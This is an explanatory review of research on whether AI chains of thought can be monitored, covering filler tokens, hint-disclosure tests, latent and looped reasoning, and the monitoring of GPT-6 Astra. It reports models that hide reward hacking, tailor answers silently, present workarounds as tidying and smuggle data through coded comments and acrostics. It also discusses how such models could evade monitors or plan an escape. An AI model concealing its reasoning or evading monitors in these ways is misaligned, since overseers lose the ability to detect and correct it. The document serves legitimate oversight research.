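Mathematics problems mix many skills, so researchers also study unwritten reasoning with simpler *multi-hop* questions, such as "Who was president of the United States when the author of *Beloved* was born?" The model has to get from the book to Toni Morrison, from her to her birth year, 1931, and from 1931 to Herbert Hoover. If it must answer immediately, it has to work out both intermediate facts in its hidden states.

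A transformer could fail to answer a question even if it has learned every fact required, because a name it works out in a late layer can't reach an earlier layer that looks up birth years. It could also succeed without reasoning if the answer to that exact question was in its training data. So a correct answer to a question about famous people is weak evidence that the model combined the facts.

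*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites 2025 work by Balesni, Korbak and Evans as showing that leading models can do multi-hop reasoning without a chain of thought. The LessWrong post reports a more recent result on a task that requires following a chain of lookups. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent right when it had to answer at once. Astra got every question right, with chains of up to ten hops.

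A network can follow ten hops in four rounds, rather than ten sequential steps, by combining neighbouring links in pairs, as with the swaps of cups. The perfect score doesn't show whether Astra uses this shortcut. Either way, Astra no longer needs to write anything down to follow short chains of dependent facts.

### Meaningless tokens that help

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether models can use text to compute even when the text means nothing. They showed 13 models ten solved examples and then a problem. Between the problem and the answer, they inserted *filler tokens*, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it could not contain information about any particular answer.

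The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and counting how many variables a piece of code assigns. The counting task was so easy for most of the models that filler made no difference. The table gives accuracy on the other two tasks for seven of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
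|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The largest gain reported in the paper's summary is 13 points. The results also include a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but that figure deserves little weight. The researchers could not insert the filler themselves for this model, which may have affected which answers they could count. Judging by the published margins of error, its score with filler is also based on less than a tenth as many answers as most of the other scores.

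None of the seven models with publicly available weights clearly improved on the arithmetic task, though several improved on multiplication. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task. GPT-5.5 already got more than 98 percent right on both, so it had almost no room to improve.

The kind of filler matters too. Counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's accuracy at multiplication, but other fillers improved it. Some of these, including the digits of pi, lowered accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced the accuracy of a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, to almost zero. It had begun to write at length instead of giving short answers, so the filler had changed its behaviour rather than its ability to calculate.

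### Why filler works

The obvious explanation is that filler tokens give the model extra columns of hidden states, which let it do more computation in parallel but not more dependent steps in a row. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products, which can all be computed at the same time.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for this computation inside Qwen3-235B while it counted variables. They trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the hidden states at the filler tokens. The classifier did better when the filler was a list of animals, which helped the model a lot, than when it was a Fibonacci sequence, which helped only slightly. They also copied hidden states from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying those from the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers closed more than 90 percent of the accuracy gap between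 the two.

These results fit the explanation, but the researchers are cautious about it. The classifier shows that the hidden states contain information about the answer, but the model might not use it. Early-layer states could also influence later computation without containing any partial results.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that filler tokens provide extra working space. The researchers blocked the filler tokens from receiving information from anything before them, including the question. On multiplication problems without solved examples, the gain remained. Tokens with no access to the question can't help work out its answer, so the benefit here must have come from something else. The researchers suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or where the answer falls in the text. Filler in the prompt might also lead the model to treat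 the problem as one that needs more care.

They also tried to strengthen the effect through training, and mostly failed. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B used some fillers much more than others, but the advantage over using no filler did not last when they tested the model afterwards.

Astra's results are similarly mixed. In the LessWrong post, ten filler tokens raised its score in competition mathematics by 2 points, a hundred by nearly 10, and five hundred by about 12. A thousand brought no further gain. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

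The experiment most relevant to monitoring gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal, which was to multiply two numbers as usual but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. When the product was odd, the model followed this rule 44.5 percent of the time with filler and 33.5 percent without, and its multiplication did not get worse. The text contains no trace of the decision. This decision is easy, though, because a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler brought no significant gain on rules that depended on dividing by 3 or 7. Baherwani and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration of ability in an artificial setting, and note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from a real chain of thought.

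Still, the experiment shows that a token can help a model reach an answer even when the token's meaning plays no part. A long, harmless chain of thought contains thousands of tokens, and a model might use some of them this way.

### The coverage that necessity guarantees

A model's ability to do a task without a chain of thought (its no-CoT capability) sets a minimum for coverage, the share of its reasoning that appears in the text. If the model can do the whole task in its hidden states, the minimum is zero, and a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway.

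For longer tasks, the minimum a model has to write down falls as it becomes able to do more reasoning unwritten. Suppose a plan would take a person six hours, and a model can work it out in pieces, writing down only the result of each piece. If it can do six minutes' worth at a time, it needs 60 pieces and has to write down 59 intermediate results. If it can do 40 minutes' worth, it needs nine pieces and eight intermediate results. The calculation is crude, because reasoning doesn't divide so neatly and a model often fails on problems near its horizon. But it shows that a monitor could lose most of what it reads long before a model can do the whole plan unwritten.

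The results a model still writes down might also be less revealing. To continue with a plan, a model needs its earlier decision but not a record of the reason for it, and the reason is often what would make a monitor suspicious. Recent models are also better at controlling what they write, so a developer can rely less on them to mention the reason when they don't need to.

### Dangerous plans above and below the line

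The necessity claim still covers the kind of plan Korbak and colleagues had in mind, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, if the plan is too hard for the model to work out without writing. It never covered harms that take one bad decision, such as approving a code change despite noticing a flaw in it, or deliberately failing a test. Plans that would take a person perhaps ten minutes to half an hour to think through fall between these. The limit for the earlier models in UK AISI's tests was six minutes on that scale, so these plans required writing until 2026, but Astra may be able to work them out without it.

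Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how much someone could plan in that time. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking steps would help, and that a model could have such thoughts repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too short for ambitious long-term planning if AI companies are moderately competent, but doubted that they would be.

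A model can repeat a short piece of reasoning at every token, but to build a long argument from such pieces, it has to write some of the results down. It can do this in a chain of thought, but also in a file it edits or a message it sends. The model can read these later, and so can a monitor that watches its actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it suggests the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Both views are consistent with the rise in no-CoT capability, but more tasks now count as needing less reasoning.

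Performance in mathematics could be a poor guide to how much harmful planning a model can do without writing it down. A student may spend most of 40 minutes looking for the right idea, while a model that has read thousands of competition problems might recognise the idea at once and have only a short calculation left. Sabotaging an unfamiliar company's software has fewer familiar patterns, and may be more like KenKen, where each choice restricts the next and Astra's horizon is 15 seconds. If so, 40 minutes greatly overstates how much Astra could plan this way.

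A plan against an overseer also has to be more reliable than an attempt at a mathematics problem, because a model whose plans fail half the time will probably be caught. In the test, getting half of the answers right is a good result. On the curve with a horizon of 18.7 minutes, Astra succeeds 80 percent of the time only on problems of about a minute and a half.

The error could also go in the other direction. Some harmful decisions depend more on judgement than on calculation, and people may take a long time over judgements that a model makes in one pass. In the LessWrong post, Astra's longest measurable horizon on the short-answer tasks was 2.6 hours, for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions alone. On open-ended questions about strategic scheming, which allowed a written answer but no separate reasoning, Astra scored 85 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 36 percent. These tasks resemble the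 plans that worry overseers more than competition mathematics does, but the open-ended set has only 97 questions, and Astra's horizon on it could be anywhere from 40 minutes to far longer than any problem in the suite.

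## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning the model used

A model that can work out an answer in its hidden states may still write out reasoning first, and that reasoning may not describe how the model reached the answer. Since nobody can list the steps a model used, researchers change something they control, usually the prompt, and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change.

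### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A", where A is wrong. If the model switches to A, they read its chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint as a reason. The result is a rate:

disclosure rate = (answers that moved to the hint, with the hint given as a reason) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

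Suppose a model answers 200 questions with and without a hint. Adding the hint changes 50 answers to the hinted one, and 12 of those 50 chains of thought mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 12/50, or 24 percent. But models answer with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed anyway. If the hint caused only 45 of the changes, including all 12 disclosed ones, the rate is 12/45, or 27 percent.

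Turpin and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023 and found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and the models disclosed only a minority of the hints they used, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Rewarding correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but it soon levelled off. The models also failed to mention reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training scores them), even though nobody had trained them against a monitor. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out. Even so, reasoning models do better than older ones on such tests, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* notes.

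A bias can also reach a model without anyone stating it. An assistant that reads someone's email might infer their politics and slant its advice to match. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 5,000 prompts of this kind, including one about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A clue to the person's views appears either in their message or in data from a tool. It either summarizes those views plainly or consists of raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer them.

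The researchers set a stricter standard than mentioning the clue. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer, because a text can note someone's preference and then argue for it without connecting the two. They also measured how often models tailored their answers silently:

silent tailoring = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

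If 100 of 200 answers follow the preference and 70 of those 100 state the decision to follow it, the rate of silent tailoring is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. This rate is more useful to an overseer than the disclosure rate alone, because a model that rarely discloses but also rarely follows the preference does little harm.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The rate of silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools. The models could read the clues, since each of the 11 models tested separately identified the preference more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly.

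Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information shrank the difference between tools and user messages in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because silent tailoring to user messages became more common. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. A second model graded the same texts and reproduced the main findings, but it found more stated decisions for every model tested. Some answers may also have matched the user's preference by chance. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave no firm answer without the clue, but a model that takes a side for other reasons will sometimes take the user's.

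### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, its reply described adding the 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

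The model gave this explanation after its answer, without having written any working. The explanation resembles the reasons people invent for choices they didn't make, and it is weak evidence about text that a model writes while solving a problem. Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to that case. The model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate. When a user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. This text fails on faithfulness as well as coverage, because the calculation it describes didn't produce the number. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the internal steps matched the written ones. The method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even on short prompts, so researchers can use it to show that a particular stated step was false but not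 to measure how often this happens.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied whole chains of thought from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways:

- A *probe*, a small classifier that they had trained on the model's hidden states, predicted the answer.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
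- A second model read the text so far and said which answer it had reached, if any.

On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, with zero meaning equal rates.

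| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one easy example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The researchers call such text *performative*. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the accuracy.

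"Theatre" may be too harsh a word. A student who is nearly sure of an answer might still check the other options, and occasionally change her mind as a result. A probe can also find information that the model hasn't yet acted on, though the forced answers are good evidence that the model could already use it. But the text omits how confident the model already was, so someone auditing a decision would misjudge when the model made it, and perhaps why.

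A written change of mind is some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1 to easier questions, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. Remarks such as "wait" or a sudden realisation were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a change of mind appeared in the text and when the probe's prediction shifted.

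Another method is to alter the text and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them, replaced them with filler or inserted mistakes. Larger models seemed to depend less on their text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes later work in which model size mattered less than the task and the training. The text influenced the answer more when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. This agrees with the difference between easy and hard questions in the probe study.

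### What a monitor needs to know

A monitor can detect what a model plans to do even when the written reasoning gives the wrong reason for it. For example, a model might write that it will skip the slow tests because the user is in a hurry. The real cause may be that skipping tests earned reward in training, but the monitor still learns that the model plans to skip them.

Guan and colleagues built their measures around this idea in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behavior, so it depends on the monitor as well as the text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues use. In the first, researchers change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. In the second, the monitor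 has to find evidence that the model took a valid route to a correct answer. In the third, it has to detect conduct such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

For the tests that change the prompt, the metric has to allow for answers that the change didn't cause. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. At least this fraction of the hinted answers needed the hint:

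R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitor's sensitivity is the share of hinted answers it flags, divided by R and capped at 1. Suppose 50 of 100 runs give the hinted answer with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 30 of the 50, so R is 30/50, or 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, its sensitivity is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8.

To penalise false alarms, Guan and colleagues multiply this by the geometric mean of two other rates: how often the monitor correctly raises no alarm when the hint is present but the model gives another answer, and how often it correctly raises no alarm when there is no hint. If both rates are 0.9, the final score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

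The figure of 0.8 is an upper bound, because it assumes that all 24 flags fell on the 30 answers that the hint caused. Fu and colleagues prove this bound and add a lower one. In this example, 20 of the flags could have fallen on answers that the model would have given anyway, which would leave 4 of the 30 caught, or 13 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 80 percent, and more runs would not narrow that range. The two bounds are equal only when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so the best tests use outcomes that almost never happen by accident.

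Chains of thought often do well by this practical standard. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite several groups, including Guan and colleagues, who showed that access to the chain of thought often improves monitoring substantially. Fu and colleagues report that monitors also caught reward hacking in coding more effectively when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

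The benefit was much smaller in the study of tailored advice. Gema and colleagues measured how often a capable monitor gave a higher suspicion score to a transcript in which the model had adopted the preference than to one in which it hadn't. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the monitor reached 71 to 73 percent. Showing the monitor the chain of thought as well as the answer raised this rate by only 1 or 2 points when the clue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained 2 to 3 points in every condition. One likely reason the chain of thought helped more with coding is that cheating on a test usually takes a plan, whereas a model can slant its advice without one.

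### When the model needs the text

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish text that does some of the computing a task requires from text that rationalises an answer the model has already reached, and they expect monitoring to work in the first case. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this distinction is too coarse, because a model may need to write to reach its answer without needing to write about what the monitor is meant to detect. The paper separates four levels, shown here for a monitor that checks whether a patient's age affected a diagnosis.

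| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It could name the disease at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can allow for age in a single pass afterwards |
| 2 | Taking age into account | Age tilts the written working itself, so the model can't simply add its effect at the end |
| 3 | Many passes in a row devoted mainly to age | It has to reason at length about what the patient's age implies |

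In their main experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, medical records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. For each fact in a record, they compared up to 2,000 chains of thought written with the fact in the prompt to as many written without it. They then kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis when it had to answer immediately, so the text couldn't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

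The patient's sex affected at least 19 percent of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) affected at least 24 percent, but these two facts almost never appeared in the text as reasons. The percentages use the same formula as R above. For example, if the model were right 50 percent of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40.5 percent without it, the fraction would be 9.5/50, or 19 percent.

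To find where the fact had its influence, the researchers also took chains of thought written without it, found the point at which the model settled on an answer, and revealed the fact only then. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning didn't mention the fact as a reason. The patient's sex may have slightly changed which symptoms the model dwelt on, much as a shopper may find one pair of stockings finer because of its position.

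This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a chain of thought to reveal discrimination. It is less clearly a problem for catching sabotage, which seems more likely to require sustained reasoning about the sabotage itself. Bürger and colleagues didn't find failures at that level, and they expect monitoring to work there if the reasoning is long enough. They tested only harmless tasks, on four models with at most 31 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that "key" influences are hard to define. A model could also get full marks on their test by listing every fact in the record as important.

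### Shorter reasoning

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers have an incentive to train models to write less. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write shorter chains of thought. They used a fixed length limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. These methods, with different targets, produced 15 trained versions.

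One measure of faithfulness is how much a model's chain of thought helps an outsider predict its behavior. Other models receive the model's answer and chain of thought for one case, such as a patient, and predict its answer for a similar case. The score is the improvement in accuracy from the chain of thought, as a share of the possible improvement. If predictions are 60 percent accurate without the chain of thought and 72 percent accurate with it, the score is 12 of a possible 40 points, or 30 percent.

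Training lowered this score significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. For one model, a target length shortened the text by about 70 percent and lowered the score from 38 to 21 percent. But another model's score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent even though its text became 65 percent shorter.

Most of the losses came from the models becoming less consistent. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1 percent of the others. Afterwards it predicted diabetes for 91 percent of patients with diabetic levels, about half of those with slightly raised levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its text still named glucose as the main factor. This may have been true of each answer, but it was much less useful for predicting the next one. The lower score is therefore only partly evidence that the text had become less faithful to the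 model's reasoning.

Shortening the reasoning did less harm to monitoring. On the prompts about users' preferences, no trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original on Guan and colleagues' scale. On medical questions with a misleading remark, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", training usually lowered the score by 0.1 or less. Only the shortest target length caused a large drop, from 0.87 to 0.62 for one model. Some of the shortened texts left out the remark, while others included it but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop in score depended on how much training had shortened a model's usual text rather than on its final length.

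### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers can also train in the other direction, but one obvious method is dangerous. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking taught it to hide its intention and keep hacking.

Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought for making its answer easier to predict, without judging what the text says. They sample several chains and answers for the same prompt, then compare an answer's probability after its own chain with its average probability across all the chains. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, a reader can learn a lot about the answer from its chain, so the reward is high. If the answer is equally probable after every chain, its chain gets no reward. A second term penalises the model when the answers that follow a given text change, to discourage it from giving ordinary sentences a private meaning.

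They first shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS 120B, which lowered its score for complete and readable text on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56.3 percent of the loss while keeping 80.2 percent of the reduction in length. It recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss on competition mathematics.

A harder test used a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor.

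| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of solutions to about 17 percent. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, rather than being more open about its cheating. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

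Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach by training models on pairs of prompts, with and without a planted hint, and encouraging them to describe how the hint affected their answers. All three training methods generally raised both the upper and lower bounds on detection, after allowing for false alarms. But for one model and one kind of hint, the upper bound rose by 12 points while the lower bound fell by 6, so it is unclear whether the monitor became better at catching answers that the hint caused. A model could also learn to talk about hints in general without becoming more accurate about when they mattered.

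### Whether the words mean what they appear to mean

All of this assumes that a monitor can understand the text, but training by reward does little to keep it understandable. Boppana and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers tends to favour text that is relevant and true, but not text that is brief or clear.

In a case mentioned by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised models for the number of words they wrote, and some models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter presumably counted very few. A monitor that reads Chinese would have missed little, and the penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability. A private vocabulary would be much worse for monitoring, and the mathematics of written steps doesn't rule one out. Bürger and colleagues predict that monitoring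 will work on long, dedicated reasoning, except when that reasoning is illegible.

Text can also look like ordinary English without working as ordinary English does. This worry underlies the objection to calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the name makes people mistake the tokens for steps a human might take, and that it leads researchers into questionable work.

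*Beyond Semantics* (2025) tests the idea by training some models only on mazes and their solutions, and others also on a written record of a standard search method. A program could check every step of the record, so the researchers could judge the steps separately from the final path. The paper's subtitle refers to the "unreasonable effectiveness of reasonless intermediate tokens". If tokens can help without making sense, a chain of thought that looks sensible may have helped for some reason other than what it says.

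The gains from filler tokens support this view, but they are small compared with those from real reasoning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two explanations for why written steps might help. They might supply useful facts and intermediate results, or each extra token might give the model more computation. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the text's length while keeping the same facts, operations and results. The paper's evidence favours the first explanation.

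Another reply accepts most of the objection. *State over Tokens* (2025) agrees that the text is not a faithful explanation of the computation, but holds that it is still an important part of producing the answer. On this view, the tokens are a saved state that serves as working memory rather than as a report. Even *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), whose title supports Kambhampati's position, grants that visible text can be part of the reasoning when a task requires written intermediate steps.

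I think the objection is right about explanation but less damaging to monitoring. If the words "Let's hack" reliably come before cheating, a monitor can use them whether or not they are part of the reasoning the model used. Researchers have to test that reliability for each kind of behaviour, because readable text is no evidence of it. Most existing tests also judge a whole response at once and, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out, don't examine what each step contributed. A monitor that finds one clear, harmless sentence therefore can't tell whether the answer depended on it.

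## Models built to reason outside text, and ways to read them

A monitor can read only the steps that a model writes. Since 2024, researchers have built models designed to do some of their reasoning in hidden states, usually to save computation or to avoid committing to one idea too early. Some of these models feed a hidden state back in where a word would normally go. Others run the same layers several times before producing each word.

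### Feeding a hidden state back in

At the end of a forward pass, an ordinary transformer turns its last hidden state into a score for every token. The software picks one token and looks up a list of numbers that stands for it, and those numbers enter the first layer on the next pass. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the token out of this cycle. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), has four steps:

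1. The model reads the question and a marker that switches it to latent reasoning.
2. It uses its last hidden state directly as the next input, without choosing a token.
3. It repeats this several times.
4. A second marker switches it back to text, and it writes the answer.

A hidden state can hold much more information than a token. A state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. The model can use only a small part of this capacity, but it can represent several options at once. Suppose a route from A could go through B or C, and only C leads to the goal. A model that writes its reasoning has to name one of them and may have to backtrack, while a Coconut model can carry both forward and drop B later. Hao and colleagues report that this helped on certain search-heavy logic problems, where Coconut did better than a written chain of thought.

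Each hidden state that the model feeds back also gives it another run through all its layers, so it can do long serial reasoning without text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied a later method of this kind called CODI. CODI trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to answer from hidden states, and trains its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. Their model has 16 layers and feeds back six hidden states, so it can run through its layers about seven times, or 112 layers in a row, before it writes a word.

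CODI answered 55.5 percent of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 61.9 percent for the same base model trained to write its steps and 25.5 percent for one trained to answer immediately. The hidden states therefore seem to provide much of the accuracy gain that written steps do. On common-sense questions, the model trained to answer immediately scored highest, at 68.3 percent, so perhaps neither hidden nor written reasoning helped there.

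### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the written tokens but fits more computation between them. Jonas Geiping and colleagues presented a well-known version in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model, Huginn, has two layers that take in the text, a block of four layers that it runs repeatedly, and two layers that produce the next token. After each run, the block's output goes back in at the bottom of the block. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a formula for the resulting depth:

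effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

With 32 loops, Huginn has an effective depth of 132 layers (4 + 32 × 4), although it stores only eight. With 64 loops, the effective depth is 260.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, wrongly describes the final answer as such a model's only output in natural language. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but making an ordinary model larger can do the same.

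The two designs also differ in how much hidden reasoning they allow. Coconut can reason without writing for as long as it keeps feeding hidden states back. A looped model normally has to write a token once it finishes its loops, and the next token's first loop can't use results from the previous token's last loop. This limit depends on how the model stores results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use. If a developer lets all the loops share one store to save memory, the first loop for a new token can read the last loop's results for the previous token. Serial reasoning can then continue from token to token through the store, and the written words could be filler.

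### Neuroscience as a reason to leave text

Both papers appeal to research on the brain. Hao and colleagues argue that "language space may not always be optimal for reasoning". They cite imaging studies, including those by Monti and by Amalric and Dehaene, in which the language network stays largely inactive while people reason. They also cite the argument by Fedorenko and colleagues that language is mainly for communication. Geiping and colleagues begin by observing that much human thought happens in recurring patterns of brain activity before a person speaks, though they acknowledge that people also write down intermediate results.

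The brain research is a good reason to try these designs but weak evidence that they will work better. Scans of people solving syllogisms can't show whether a transformer does better with a hidden state than with a word as its next input. The research also doesn't address using text as working memory, which is the main reason a transformer needs text. The comparison between looping and recurring brain activity is closer, because looping gives a transformer some of the feedback it otherwise lacks. But Huginn repeats one small block for a limited time before each word, whereas a person can think silently for an hour.

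Engineers will probably decide the matter on cost and accuracy. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. But adding more loops doesn't seem to help indefinitely. According to an AI-written survey of the research in the September 2026 blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, loop counts have fallen as models have grown. Huginn used an average of 32 in training, a later family called Ouro uses four, and the largest looped model in the survey uses two.

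### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model days later with a safety report, which confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor but did not say that recurrent depth was the reason.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models | OpenAI |
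| Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought | OpenAI and UK AISI |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information |
| Recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor | Some outside researchers suspect this, and nobody has shown it |

Sources differ on how OpenAI responded to the report. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that the company disputes it and says it did not intend for Astra to write less reasoning. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm that it uses looping. But the September blog post attributes the claim about limits to The Information's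 article.

The system card gives much more detail about monitorability. OpenAI used its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and compared how well it judged Astra's behaviour with how well it judged its own. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra for most lengths of text, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Most of the gap came from short or empty chains of thought in which Astra left out the evidence.

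On one set of health questions, the gap between Astra and Sol remained even in longer texts. A patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the gap largely closed in longer texts. In short ones, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, partly because it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying, while Sol more explicitly described getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

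Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, but in one test this was because it was worse at hiding information. Both models had to smuggle out confidential sales figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments in a web page, while Sol hid them in places like acrostics and image data. When the monitor had access to both the text and the actions, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

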